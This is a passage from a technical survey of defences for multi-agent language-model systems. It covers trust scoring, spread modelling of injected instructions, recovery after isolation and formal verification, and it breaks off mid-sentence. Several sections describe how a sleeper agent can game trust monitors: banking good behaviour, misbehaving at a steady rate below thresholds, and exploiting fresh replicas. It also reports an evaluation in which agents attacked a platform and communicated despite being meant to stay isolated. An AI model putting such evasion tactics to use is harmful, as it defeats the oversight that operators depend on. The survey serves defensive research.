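Updating the scores adds about 12 points to the blocking rate and removes nearly two thirds of the false alarms. But even without this step, the system blocked far more attacks than AgentShield, so updating the scores explains only part of its advantage. It is also unclear why adding screening to the jury doubles the blocking rate, since screening only determines which instructions the jury sees.

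### Saving up trust

Li and colleagues claim that a single malicious act can make trust collapse. Their update rule allows this only if the agent has a short record or the penalty is very large. An agent with g good acts and b bad ones, all of equal weight, has the score

T = g / (g + Ψb),

which is below 0.3 when b > 7g/(3Ψ). The table uses an illustrative penalty of 10 and a weight of 1, with no negative evidence at the start. The last column adds a forgetting factor, which the DynaTrust rule does not include.

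| Good acts first | Bad acts until isolation | With γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 |
| 200 | 47 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 467 | 5 |

An attacker can therefore build up trust through good behaviour and abuse it later. The penalty would have to exceed 466 for the system to isolate the attacker after 200 good acts and one bad one. Giving critical tasks a higher weight helps only partly. If the good acts have weight 1 and the bad ones weight 5, the attacker can still commit ten bad acts after 200 good ones before the system isolates it.

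Li and colleagues do not give values for the penalty or the weight. They list α = 0.95 and β = 0.25 among their best settings without explaining them. If these are the starting values, a new agent scores 0.79 instead of the stated 1.0, but the middle-column results for 20 and 200 good acts stay the same.

Li and colleagues' case study, which covers 100 turns with 20 attacks, contradicts their claim about sudden collapse. The sleeper's score dropped after several attacks, including those at turns 7 and 34, then partly recovered. It fell below the threshold only at turn 69, when it reached 0.226. Li and colleagues present the delay as an advantage because occasional mistakes do not lead to isolation. The jury can also block individual attacks while the agent remains in the system.

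With a forgetting factor of 0.95, a long record never counts for more than about 20 recent acts. But bad acts also fade, to a tenth of their original weight after 45 more acts. Faster forgetting also makes the score more sensitive to chance. With a factor of 0.8, one bad act lowers the score of even a perfect record to 0.29, so a single false alarm would isolate an honest agent. If DynaTrust's false alarms were spread evenly, this would happen about once every 45 harmless tasks.

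Forgetting does not stop an attacker who misbehaves at a steady rate. With a penalty of 10, the trust score of an agent that misbehaves on every sixth action stays just above 0.3 indefinitely, whether γ is 0.95 or the system forgets nothing. A mix of five HumanEval tasks to every AdvBench task has the same proportion of harmful requests.

### The replica

The replica keeps the isolated agent's role and neighbours and loses only its memory and its bad score. Whether it is safe depends on where the fault was:

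- Memory: if the problem was a planted instruction in the agent's memory, the replica starts without it.
- Model: if training gave the model a hidden trigger, a replica running the same model has the trigger too.
- Role instructions: if an attacker altered them, the replica inherits the altered version.
- A neighbour: if another agent supplied the harmful text, the replica can receive it again.

Suppose W3's notes contain an instruction from a supplier's e-mail, and W5 follows it until the system isolates W5. W5's replica then reconnects to W3, which still has the notes.

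The replica also starts with a clean trust score, so if the fault persists, each replacement allows another round of bad acts. With a penalty of 10, the agent could do harm five times in every 25 acts, be replaced, and continue at the same rate. It would be safer to find the cause before reconnecting the replica, or to start it with a low score and no access to payments.

In the case study, the replica's score reached about 0.95 within three turns, and the replica blocked a new attack at turn 89. This shows that replacement can work when the new copy is clean, but the case study did not test a replica that inherits the fault.

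### Does more trust mean more danger?

If agents check one another less, they work faster, but a hijacked agent can do more harm. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this the trust-vulnerability paradox. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust-Gated Capability Control* that paper's main finding, which was that raising the trust level between agents increased task success in several frameworks but also made agents reveal more than they should and exceed their authorisation.

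The original paper distinguishes how readily an agent accepts another's claims from what that acceptance authorises and from how quickly the system can withdraw permission. The trade-off is strongest when a single trust level controls all three. For example, the checker can believe W1's invoice totals without letting W1 change suppliers' bank details. Trust is also less dangerous when it follows actual reliability, though a sleeper agent behaves reliably until it attacks.

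The paper's own defences divide sensitive information among agents or add a guardian that monitors what they disclose. Nipu and colleagues instead change how the system calculates trust scores and what each score allows an agent to do.

### Turning scores into permissions

Trust-Gated Capability Control keeps five scores for each agent. They measure whether its claims are accurate (the epistemic score), whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it stays within its role, how it treats others and whether it follows the organisation's rules. Each is a beta score with a forgetting factor γ and a penalty ω. If an agent passes a check with probability ρ, its score approaches

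T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ω = 3, the trust score of an agent that passes 90% of checks approaches 0.75, while the score of one that passes 30% approaches about 0.13. The parameter γ affects only how quickly the score approaches its long-run value.

A low score also reduces the scores that depend on it. If score ℓ depends on an earlier score k to a degree C_ℓk between 0 and 1, the system multiplies T_ℓ by 1 − C_ℓk(1 − T_k). It then combines the adjusted scores T̃_ℓ with weights w_ℓ that add up to 1:

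Φ = (Σ w_ℓ T̃_ℓ^p)^(1/p), with p < 0.

This average stays close to the weakest score. With equal weights and p = −6, four scores of 0.9 and one of 0.3 give 0.39, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.78. The system raises the weights of the kinds of failure that have recently caused the most harm.

Each permission requires a minimum value for Φ and may also require minimums for particular scores. The system checks these minimums at every step and withdraws the permission when the agent no longer meets them. Nipu and colleagues suggest doing this with short-lived access tokens in existing agent protocols, so withdrawal may also have to wait for a token to expire.

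### What the theorems assume

The main theorem covers an agent that keeps cooperating while another of its scores falls to δ or less. Its combined score is then at most κδ, where κ = (smallest weight)^(1/p), so it loses every permission with a threshold above κδ. With equal weights and p = −6, κ is about 1.31, so an agent loses a permission that requires 0.55 once any of its scores falls to 0.42, however well it behaves otherwise.

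The guarantee weakens as the weights become more unequal. If the smallest weight falls to 0.01, κ rises to about 2.15 and the general bound ensures revocation only at a score of 0.26. An attacker might exploit this by causing failures of a different kind, which would shift weight away from the score that should expose the attacker.

Nipu and colleagues assume that every score has an informative check, that the designer knows how the scores depend on one another, and that the deployer has set suitable thresholds. Their argument depends mostly on the first assumption. A sleeper that answers every test question correctly and lies only about one large payment keeps a high epistemic score, so the theorem does not apply to it.

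They also bound how long revocation takes. After an agent's reliability drops, the influence of its old record shrinks by a factor of γ at each step. Its expected evidence therefore comes within a small distance ε of its new level after a number of steps proportional to

log(1/ε) / log(1/γ).

With γ = 0.985, the old record's influence takes about 305 steps to fall to 1%. Revocation usually happens much earlier, because the score only has to cross the threshold. The proof concerns average evidence, so an individual run can take longer. An agent that can empty an account in one step can also do so before its score changes.

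The evidence comes from a simulation of a single agent, with random numbers in place of a language model. At step 80, the chance of passing the epistemic check fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, while the chance of passing the behaviour check stayed at 0.93. Over 400 runs, the agent lost its permission after 3.1 steps on average. A check of 20,000 random combinations found no violation of the bounds on Φ, which confirms the algebra but does not test security.

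The average of 3.1 steps partly reflects the choice of threshold. Under the stated settings, the expected epistemic score alone would take about ten steps to fall below 0.55, and about 22 to reach the 0.42 at which the theorem guarantees revocation with equal weights. The combined score must therefore have been close to the threshold before the attack. An honest agent that close to the threshold could lose its permission after a few unlucky checks, but Nipu and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They also do not state their values of C_ℓk, which affect how close the combined score was to the threshold.

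## How compromise spreads when contacts change

A trust score measures one agent at a time, but a compromised agent can pass on the text that compromised it. Yang and colleagues list several such attacks, including Prompt Infection, which spreads malicious instructions from agent to agent, and CORBA, which spreads behaviour that blocks the system. Epidemiologists have long studied the same problem for diseases. Their models give a threshold below which an outbreak dies out, and later work extends this threshold to contacts that change.

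### The threshold in a fixed graph

In the susceptible–infected–susceptible (SIS) model, an agent counts as infected while it holds a malicious instruction or a false claim that it may pass on. At each step, an infected agent:

- infects each agent it has a message edge to with probability b
- recovers with probability d, for example because the system clears its context.

Recovery brings no immunity, so the agent can catch the infection again, even in the same step.

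Let A be a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if j can infect i, and a 0 otherwise. While infection is rare, the agents' probabilities of being infected change approximately as follows, where I is the identity matrix:

p(t + 1) = [(1 − d)I + bA] p(t)

In the long run, the infection grows or shrinks by a factor of 1 − d + bλ per step, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. It dies out if bλ < d.

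The value of λ depends on how the links are arranged. Seven fully linked agents have λ = 6, so b must be less than a sixth of d. Ten agents in a ring have λ = 2. If the ten are instead linked only through one hub agent, λ rises to 3, even though there is one fewer link. A one-way pipeline without loops has λ = 0, so any infection in it eventually dies out.

An infection can do harm before it dies out. Suppose b = 0.5 and d = 0.8 in the team of seven that pays suppliers, and its edges stay the same from time 3 on. The only loops run from the coordinator through W1 or W5 to the checker and back. This makes λ the cube root of 2, so the infection shrinks by about 17% per step. But an instruction that starts in W4 at time 1 still has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of reaching the payment agent by time 4. The company's safety property can therefore fail even when the system is below the threshold.

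### Multiplying the snapshots

Prakash, Tong and colleagues (2010), in *Virus Propagation on Time-Varying Networks*, extended the threshold to changing graphs. For a sequence of snapshots A_1, …, A_T that repeats, they multiply the matrices for the individual steps:

S = [(1 − d)I + bA_T] × … × [(1 − d)I + bA_1]

The infection dies out if the largest eigenvalue of S is below 1. If there is only one snapshot, this is the fixed-graph condition.

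Valdano, Ferreri and colleagues reached the same result in *Analytical computation of the epidemic threshold on temporal networks* (2014) by turning the changing graph into a larger fixed one. They copy every agent once for each time step. Each copy has a link of weight 1 − d to the same agent's next copy, and links of weight b to the next copies of the agents it can infect. A path through this larger graph is a journey in the original one, so S is a sum over all journeys through the sequence, with less weight given to those with more waiting or more handoffs.

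### Two agents that take turns

Suppose that x can infect y on odd steps, y can infect x on even steps, b = 0.9 and d = 0.5. With semicolons between the rows, the matrix for one odd step followed by one even step is:

[0.5, 0.9; 0, 0.5] × [0.5, 0; 0.9, 0.5] = [1.06, 0.45; 0.45, 0.25]

The entry 1.06 is the effect of infection in x on infection in x two steps later. It is the sum of 0.25, from x staying infected, and 0.81, from x infecting y and y infecting x back. The largest eigenvalue is about 1.26, so a small infection grows by about 26% every two steps.

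| Graph used in the calculation | Factor per step | Factor per two steps | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either snapshot alone | 0.5 | 0.25 | Dies out |
| Average of the two snapshots | 0.95 | 0.90 | Dies out |
| True sequence | – | 1.26 | Grows |
| All edges merged | 1.4 | 1.96 | Grows |

No single snapshot contains a path back to the agent that started the infection. The average of the snapshots does, but its links in both directions have half the strength. In the true sequence, each agent can pass the infection on at full strength in the step after it catches it. The merged graph overstates the danger because it allows both agents to infect each other at every step.

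For this pair, infection grows exactly when b > 1 − (1 − d)². The right-hand side is the probability that an infected agent recovers within two steps, which is 0.75 here. Using the average would give the condition b > 2d = 1, which is impossible, and using the merged graph would give only b > d = 0.5.

How long each link lasts also matters. If x can infect y for two steps and then y can infect x for two steps, the average and the merged graph stay the same, but the true growth factor is now 0.93 per four steps, so the infection dies out.

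Valdano and colleagues show that averaging works when b and d are both so small that the infection changes much more slowly than the graph. If both are a tenth of their values in the original example, the true sequence gives 0.992 per two steps and the average gives 0.990. A disease that lasts for weeks may fit this case, but an instruction that an agent follows and forwards immediately does not.

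The factor of 1.26 comes from the linearised model, which doesn't cap an agent's probability of infection at 100%. With only two agents, both will also recover at the same time sooner or later. In an exact calculation, the chance that at least one is still infected eventually falls by about 11% every two steps. In a large network above the threshold, an infection can persist for a very long time.

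### Shortcuts that are safe

Calculating S requires the whole sequence of edges, so a designer may prefer a simpler check. *Understanding and Managing Propagation on Large Networks* (Prakash, 2012) gives one for graphs in which every link works in both directions. If the best-connected snapshot would be below the threshold as a fixed graph, the changing graph is also below it.

This check can be too strict. In one of Prakash's simulations, 100 nodes alternated between being fully linked and forming a chain. The fully linked graph was above its own threshold, but the infection still died out because it shrank more during the chain steps than it grew during the fully linked ones.

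The check is unsafe for one-way edges. In the two-agent example, both snapshots have λ = 0 and pass for any b and d, yet the infection grows. Trust graphs are directed, so looking for the most dangerous snapshot can completely miss a growing infection.

The merged graph is a safe substitute for the true sequence of snapshots. It contains every edge of every snapshot, so if it is below the threshold, the sequence is too.

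Limiting the number of recipients also works and doesn't require a list of future edges. If no agent can message more than k others in one step, each infected agent leads on average to at most 1 − d + bk infected agents in the next step. The infection therefore dies out if bk < d. With b = 0.1 and d = 0.5, for example, k can be at most 4.

This argument still holds if the edges depend on which agents are infected. It also holds in an open system, provided that newcomers arrive uninfected. A newcomer that inherits notes from an infected agent breaks this condition.

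### How accurate the threshold is

Valdano and colleagues compared their threshold with simulations on six changing networks of 113 to 6,866 nodes. Three were artificial, and three came from records of human contacts, including face-to-face meetings at a conference and a school. The threshold closely matched the point at which simulated infections began to persist. The transition was least sharp in the conference network, which was the smallest.

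The threshold is harder to predict for small networks because the calculation treats each agent's infection as independent of its neighbours' infections. In a fixed graph, the real threshold is at least as high as the calculated one, so any error from this assumption overstates the risk. A team of seven is still much smaller than any network in these tests. Agents that share a language model may also all be vulnerable to the same text, which the single value b does not capture.

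The calculation also assumes that the sequence of snapshots repeats, and Chen and Porter (2022) point out in *Epidemic thresholds of infectious diseases on tie-decay networks* that both derivations depend on this assumption. Repeating a log can create paths that never existed. For example, if the link from Y to Z comes before the link from X to Y, X can reach Z through Y only when the log is repeated.

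Valdano and colleagues therefore recalculated the threshold for longer and longer parts of each log to see when it settled. It settled quickly in the artificial networks, but in the school it rose and fell with the pupils' activity during the day. A company that logs its agents only during a quiet night could underestimate the risk during working hours.

### Cutting contact as a defence

The graph changes described so far do not depend on the infection, but a defender will usually want to respond to it by cutting links to infected agents and moving the work elsewhere. In *Epidemic dynamics on an adaptive network*, Gross, Dommar D'Lima and Blasius (2006) studied what happens when healthy nodes do this.

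The network has 100,000 nodes with an average of 20 links each. At each step, an infected node infects each healthy neighbour with probability p and recovers with probability r. For every link between a healthy and an infected node, the healthy node cuts the link with probability w and links to a random healthy node instead.

An infected node therefore loses its links over time. After time t, it has about k·e^(−wt) of its original k links left. Over its typical infected period of 1/r, it infects about pk(1 − e^(−w/r))/w others. An infection can invade the network only if this number is above 1, so p must exceed

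p* = w / [k(1 − e^(−w/r))].

With r = 0.002 and no rewiring, the threshold is 0.0001. With w = 0.3, it is 0.015, which is 150 times as high.

But rewiring also adds links among healthy nodes, because a healthy node that drops a link to an infected one links to another healthy node instead. *Adaptive Dynamical Networks*, a 2023 review, explains that this matters little while few nodes are infected, since the moved links are spread over a large healthy population. Once many are infected, the links concentrate on the few healthy nodes that remain, and these can quickly catch the infection again. Some of these nodes become hubs, which help an infection spread.

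The network can then have two stable outcomes for the same values of p, r and w. With w = 0.3 and p = 0.008, a new infection dies out because p is below the threshold of 0.015. But an already widespread infection persists, and Gross and colleagues' equations imply that about 99% of nodes stay infected.

If p rises slowly past 0.015, the number of infected nodes therefore jumps. To reverse the jump, the defender has to reduce p to a second threshold, below 0.015, at which an established infection can no longer persist, or clean many nodes at once. *Simulation algorithms for Markovian and non-Markovian epidemics* (2023) reproduced this behaviour with 10,000 nodes by starting some runs with 1% of nodes infected and others with an established epidemic.

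Rewiring is still better than doing nothing in this model because it raises both thresholds. But faster rewiring hardly reduces the size of an established epidemic, and a defender who has seen rewiring stop many small outbreaks may wrongly expect it to stop a large one.

The model also assumes that healthy nodes can recognise infected ones. Suppose they miss a random 20% of infected nodes, which then keep all their links. Even if healthy nodes isolate the rest instantly, the invasion threshold can rise at most fivefold, because the missed nodes alone cause a fifth of the original infections. At w = 0.3, the increase falls from 150-fold to just under fivefold, so better detection would help far more than faster rewiring.

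Infected agents may also choose new contacts. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) mentions a later model by Risau-Gusman and Zanette in which infected nodes can change their connections too. An infected person might do this by staying at home, but a hijacked agent could look for other agents with valuable permissions.

In the team of seven, the coordinator reconnected the checker from W2 to W5, which looked clean but had received W4's notes through W3. A coordinator that moves work away from suspected agents could keep repeating this mistake, while the remaining agents become busier hubs. Cutting a link never raises the threshold's λ, so the risk comes from the replacement link.

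### Experiments with language-model agents

Work on language-model agents started with fixed graphs. NetSafe, by Yu and colleagues (2025), examines how vulnerable different graph structures are, and Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that topology affects how far an attack reaches. According to Zhu and colleagues, G-Safeguard, by Wang and colleagues (2025), looks for attacks in the graph of agents' messages and then changes the topology to limit them. Once a defence changes links, the fixed-graph threshold no longer applies. If the defence only removes links, the infection has fewer routes, but adding replacements can create the hazard that Gross and colleagues found.

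GUARDIAN uses a temporal graph, which records how agents interact over time, to identify harmful participants. This graph preserves the order of messages, which a merged graph would lose. But a temporal graph can also describe a conversation in which the agents and their permitted contacts never change, so using one does not show that a defence can cope when they do change.

DynaTrust goes further by removing and replacing agents during a run. Its results give the share of attacks it blocked, but not the probability that one infected agent infects another. Tests that change membership are still unusual, since almost all the evaluations that Yang and colleagues audited keep it fixed.

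Estimating b from published attack success rates is also hard. Yang and colleagues found that 13 of the 44 evaluations calculate such a rate, but those 13 count different events. Suppose an attack succeeds in 60% of runs. If success takes one handoff, b is 0.6, but if it takes three equally risky handoffs in a row, b is about 0.84. A rate for the whole run also doesn't show whether an attack stopped at the first agent or infected several before a defence blocked it.

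To estimate b and d, an experiment has to count successful handoffs and recoveries separately and establish that the message caused the infection. Yang and colleagues found that only one of the 20 evaluations that recorded full runs explicitly reported which events depended on which.

Even a well-measured b may not be a property of the link. When Zhu and colleagues let relays rewrite messages, the effect of the route depended on the model. The change of route that made GPT-5.4 act on fewer false claims also lowered the rate of acting on them by 17 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, but raised it by 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Ten of 27 comparisons showed a large effect for at least one model, but none showed a large effect for three models.

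These tests measured actions based on false claims, not self-spreading instructions, but they still suggest that a single b for the whole network is too simple. Valdano and colleagues' method also works for directed and weighted graphs, so an analyst can give each pair of agents its own probability. Replacing one agent's model would then change the matrix even if every link stayed the same.

### What isolation leaves behind

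Isolating an infected agent cuts its connections to other agents but does not remove what it has already written. According to Yang and colleagues, its influence can survive in memory, documents, credentials, delegated rights and agents it has spawned. They found that evaluations test recovery from these effects less directly than they test prevention and containment.

The model can include a shared memory as an extra node. Suppose that n agents communicate only through this memory. At each step, an infected memory infects each reader with probability b, each infected agent contaminates the memory with probability q, and the system cleans the memory with probability c. Agents recover with probability d as before. The infection dies out if

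nbq < cd.

If there are ten agents, with b = q = 0.1 and d = 0.5, then c must be more than 0.2, so the system has to clean the memory in less than five steps on average. If it never cleans the memory, c is zero and the condition always fails.

Isolating the original agent doesn't help if the memory is already contaminated. Under the same assumptions, a clean replacement that reads the memory at every step has an 88% chance of becoming infected at least once within 20 steps. Clearing the replacement's context would only expose it to the same risk again.

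Some stored influence fades. Chen and Porter model contacts whose strength rises with each interaction and then decays, so infection remains possible for a while after the last interaction. This model might suit a message that gradually drops out of an agent's context. However, a compromised file that agents can open at any time remains just as dangerous until someone removes or repairs it.

Recovery therefore has to cover everything derived from the original compromise. Yang and colleagues say that defenders must find these descendants, revoke inherited authority, repair stored state and check that the system is secure again. Defenders can use the influence sets I_t(v) from the start of the analysis to decide where to look, since each set lists every agent whose influence may have reached v.

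In the team of seven, W4's influence may have reached every agent present after time 4 except W1 and W2. Resetting those five would be safe only if the company also dealt with shared files and payments already in progress. A record of which notes came from which messages would let the company delete less, but such a record can miss the connection when an agent summarises a text in its own words.

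### Channels outside the designed graph

All these calculations must use the edges that agents actually use, which may differ from those the designer intended. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on a July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated at scale.

A missing edge makes the calculated threshold too optimistic. In the two-agent example, a designer who knows only the link from x to y would calculate a factor of 0.5 per step and expect the infection to disappear. But one unrecorded link from y to x, available every other step, is enough to make the infection grow.

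## Proving safety for every membership and every topology

Suppose a group adopts a proposal as soon as four members have voted for it, and each member votes once. With seven members, any two sets of four share a member, so the group cannot make two contradictory decisions. A tester could try every possible order of votes without finding a fault. But if an eighth member joins, four members can vote for one proposal and four for another.

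A tester cannot try every group size, because there are infinitely many, and an open system can reach each size in many ways. Parameterised verification is the general problem of determining, from the rules each agent follows and the changes the system permits, whether a property holds for every number of agents and every sequence of those changes.

### No program can answer every case

In 1986, Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no program can solve this problem in general, even if the system is finite at every size. The proof uses Turing machines, as the one for access rights did. For any Turing machine, there is a family of systems in which the system with n agents simulates the machine's first n steps and raises an alarm if the machine reaches its final state. A program can check any one of these systems, but the whole family is free of alarms only if the machine never reaches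 its final state, and no program can determine that for every machine.

Checking that a system is safe at every size up to a million agents does not prove that it is safe with one more, unless something else is known about the system. Every general method has to restrict the agents or the changes, or sometimes give no answer.

### Checking a few agents instead of all

A cutoff is a number of agents c such that a property holds for c agents exactly when it holds for every larger number. In the voting example, eight is a cutoff, because eight members can contradict themselves and so can any larger group. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) showed how to find cutoffs for some closed systems of identical agents. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to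 agents that join and leave.

The model consists of an environment, such as a controller, and any number of agents that follow the same template. The template lists an agent's possible states and the actions available in each. The agent's next state depends on its own action, the environment's action and the set of actions that other agents perform. Agents can join or leave at any moment. A newcomer starts in the initial state and gets an identity that no agent has used before. The number of agents that join during a run is finite but has no upper limit.

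Kouvaros and colleagues analyse an open system, which agents can join and leave, by turning it into a closed one. They add two states to the agent template, one for agents that have not joined yet and one for agents that have left. The open system has a property exactly when the closed version has it for every fixed number of agents. This works because only finitely many agents join in each run, so a closed system with enough agents can reproduce that run.

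The problem is still undecidable in general, but two restrictions help:

- In a collective system, an agent cannot tell whether another agent has chosen the same action as itself. The problem is then decidable, but such agents cannot follow a rule that only one of them may enter a tunnel at a time.
- In an interleaved system, only one action happens at a time. One agent performs it alone or with the environment, or all agents perform it together with the environment. The problem remains undecidable, but a cutoff for the closed system also applies to the open one if newcomers have to start with an action that everyone performs together and that leaves them in the same state as the others. They then cannot block anyone or cause new behaviour.

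If the program for interleaved systems finds neither a cutoff nor another proof, it gives no answer.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested the second method on trains that share a tunnel. Their program showed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, however many trains join or leave. It also showed that a red light does not always turn green again, because the light stays red forever if a train leaves the system while it is in the tunnel. In the published version of the model, a train may also wait in the tunnel forever, with the same result. A company could have this problem if a worker locks a purchase order, then leaves before preparing the payment.

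The first method confirmed three properties of robots that have to stop in a target area even though their sensors can be wrong by one position. For a track with only four positions, the program had to build a model with 1.49 million states, which took 30 seconds. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers the software for download and describes it as experimental.

This model has no trust graph, because every agent reacts to the same set of actions. It covers every membership but cannot express that W3 hears W4 while the payment agent does not. *On the Formal Verification of Diffusion Phenomena in Open Dynamic Agent Networks* (Belardinelli and Grossi, 2015) studies how information or diseases spread when both the agents and the network change. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* shows that open systems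 that meet specific conditions have a finite equivalent.

### An invariant for any number of agents

An inductive invariant can prove safety for any number of agents. If each permitted change involves only one or two agents, the proof that the change preserves the invariant is the same whether the system has seven agents or a million.

Suppose the company requires that only agents approved by the checker K can influence the payment agent P. Let A be the set of approved agents, and let I(v) be v's influence set, the agents whose influence may have reached v. The requirement is then I(P) ⊆ A.

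This condition is not strong enough to be an invariant. If W1 is approved but has read W4's notes, P's set may contain only approved agents now, but W1's next message can add W4 to it. The company therefore needs a stronger condition:

For every agent v in A, I(v) ⊆ A.

P is in A, so this includes the original condition. At the start, A contains the coordinator C, W1, W2, K and P. W3 and W4 are not approved because they read suppliers' e-mail, which counts as a message from an unapproved agent. Each agent's influence set initially contains only that agent, so the invariant holds at the start.

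| Change | Rule | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|
| An agent joins | It starts unapproved | No approved agent's set changes |
| u sends v a message | If v is approved, u must be too | I(u) contains only approved agents, so v's set gains no others |
| K approves x | Everyone else in I(x) must already be approved | All of I(x) is now in A |
| An agent leaves | Its name stays in A if it was there, and nobody can reuse it | A does not shrink |

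These rules would have stopped the attack on the team of seven. W5 received W4's notes through W3, so its influence set is at least {W3, W4, W5} and K cannot approve it. The company can still use W5 for payment requests if it starts W5 without the notes. The rules also prevent W3 from recommending W5 to the coordinator, because C is approved and W3 is not. The coordinator would have to find candidates another way, such as by asking a person.

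Now suppose K approves an agent after checking only its identity. W5 passes this check, and the invariant fails immediately because W5 is in A but W3 and W4 are not. P's set does not change yet, so a test of P alone does not detect the failure. When W5 sends K a request and K forwards it to P, W3 and W4 enter P's set.

Withdrawing an approval can also break the invariant. If K removes W1 from A after W1 has influenced P, P's set contains an unapproved agent. The company has to either reset every approved agent that W1 influenced or settle for the weaker property that agents were approved when they influenced others.

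### Searching backwards for an attack

Finding an invariant takes some skill. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) describes a method that can find one automatically. It starts from the states that must never occur, works out which states could lead to them in one step, and repeats this until it either reaches a possible initial state, which means it has found an attack, or finds no new states, which means the system is safe.

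The method covers any number of agents by representing states as formulas such as "some approved agent has read unapproved text". An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, compares the formulas. The payment example is small enough to work through by hand. We call an agent exposed once it has received a message from an unapproved or exposed agent, and we assume that K approves only agents that are not exposed.

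1. The forbidden states are those in which P is exposed.
2. P accepts messages only from approved agents, so in the state before, some approved agent was already exposed.
3. That agent must have received a message from another approved agent that was exposed, which is the same situation again, or K must have approved it while it was exposed, which the rules forbid.

The search finds no more states, and no agent is exposed at the start, so the system is safe. The search has also found the invariant that no approved agent is exposed.

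If K checks only identities, step 3 also leads to states in which an unapproved agent is exposed. Two unapproved agents, such as W3 and W4, are enough to produce such a state, so the search returns an attack in which W4 sends W3 a note, K approves W3, and W3 sends P a message.

In Felli and colleagues' example, robots try to get past a cannon whose shots destroy at least one robot at the chosen spot. The cannon can always stop a single robot, but two that move together may get through. If each shot destroys every robot at the spot, the cannon can stop any number of robots.

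Felli and colleagues prove that every answer is correct if any selection of agents may act at each step, and that the search finds an attack whenever there is one. If every agent that can act must do so, a "safe" answer is still correct, but a reported attack may be impossible.

The search may run forever on a safe system. It is guaranteed to stop if any selection of agents may act and each condition compares an agent's data only with fixed values, as "approved" does in the payment example. Many rules about trust compare agents' data with each other, such as a rule that two agents must have the same owner. The guarantee does not apply to that rule if the number of owners is unlimited.

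### Agents that choose their own contacts

*Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems* (Abd Alrahman and Piterman, 2021) presents a language for systems that rearrange their own communication. The sender of a message gives a condition, such as "robots of type 2 that are free", instead of naming recipients, so who receives the message depends on the agents' states at that moment.

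In Abd Alrahman and Piterman's example, a production line broadcasts a request for certain robots, along with the name of a private channel. Suitable robots that are free join the channel. The line can send its next assembly instruction only when every robot on the channel is ready. Abd Alrahman and Piterman also extend a standard logic for statements about time so that it can describe who a message is for. Checking such statements takes memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the system's description.

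The check applies to a given set of agents, so it covers the ways they can reconnect but not every possible membership. Each agent also supplies the information that determines whether it meets a sender's condition, which creates a security problem. If the checker addresses a message to "agents with the role of payer", a Byzantine agent can claim that role and receive the message, so a trusted program would have to assign roles.

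### Why arbitrary changes can be easier to analyse

Delzanno, Sangnier and Zavattaro, in *Parameterized Verification of Ad Hoc Networks*, study networks of unknown size and shape, where each agent has finitely many states and broadcasts messages to its current neighbours. They ask whether any agent can ever reach a given error state. This is undecidable if the links are unknown but fixed, but decidable if they can change arbitrarily at any time.

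Agents in a fixed network can test how they are linked. One broadcasts a request, a neighbour acknowledges it, and the first agent confirms. An agent that receives an unexpected message, such as a second request, drops out. If the exchange succeeds, the two agents are partners and all their other neighbours have dropped out. Repeated exchanges can arrange agents in two chains attached to a control agent. Each chain works as a counter whose value is the number of its agents in a certain state. A machine with two counters can carry out any computation, so a program that could check all such networks could also determine whether any computation ends, which no program can do.

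This test no longer works when links can change at any time, because an agent that heard no second request may have been out of range, and a chain may break. Each broadcast can reach any selection of agents, so the analysis only has to track how many agents are in each state. Delzanno and colleagues translate this into a Petri net, a model of tokens moving between places, for which the question was already known to be decidable.

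Delzanno, Sangnier and colleagues (2012) later showed in *Complexity of Parameterized Reachability in Reconfigurable Broadcast Networks* that checking for an error state takes only polynomial time. A simple procedure is enough:

1. List the states in which an agent can start.
2. Add every state that an agent in a listed state can reach by acting alone or by broadcasting.
3. Add every state that such an agent can reach by receiving a message that an agent in a listed state can send.
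4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops growing.

An agent can reach the error state exactly when that state is on the final list. If agents have 50 states, building the list takes at most 50 rounds. The procedure works because the number of agents is unlimited. Whenever an attack needs a sender in a certain state, a separate group of agents can produce one and then connect it to the others.

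Small changes to the assumptions affect the answer. *Phase-Bounded Broadcast Networks over Topologies of Communication* (2024) and *Parameterized Verification of Coverability in Well-Structured Broadcast Networks* (2018) summarise results for fixed links. *Verification of Ad Hoc Networks with Node and Communication Failures* considers failures.

| Assumption | Can a program always tell whether an agent can reach the error state? |
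|---|---|
| Fixed links, any topology | No |
| Fixed links, limited distance between any two agents | No |
| Fixed links, limited length of every path that visits no agent twice | Yes |
| Fixed links between all agents | Yes |
| Links change arbitrarily | Yes, in polynomial time |
| Messages can get lost, or agents can pause | Yes |
| Agents can crash or restart | No |

### Why this does not make real systems easy

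The fast procedure can still serve as a first check. Everything that can happen in a fixed network can also happen when links change arbitrarily, so if the procedure finds no way to reach the error state, every fixed topology and every policy for changing links is safe too. If it finds a way, the attack may depend on a link that the real system never allows. In the team of seven, for example, it would report that W3 can write to P directly. To rule this out, the company would have to include the restriction in the agents' rules, for instance by making P ignore messages without K's signature.

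The procedure also cannot limit the number of attackers, because it relies on adding as many agents as it needs. *Parameterized Analysis of Reconfigurable Broadcast Networks (Long Version)* (Balasubramanian, Guillou and Weil-Kennedy, 2022) allows upper and lower limits on the number of agents in each state, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete. These limits are fixed numbers, so they can express "at most two agents start as Byzantine" but not "fewer than a third".

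Real networks also change at a limited rate. *Parameterized verification of synchronization in constrained reconfigurable broadcast networks* (Balasubramanian, Bertrand and Markey, 2018) studies whether all agents can reach a certain state together. The problem is undecidable if only a constant number of links can change between two broadcasts. If the limit grows with the number of agents, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A more realistic model can therefore be much harder to analyse than one with no limit.

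### What a theorem about language-model agents would need

A comparable theorem for agents built on language models would need three assumptions:

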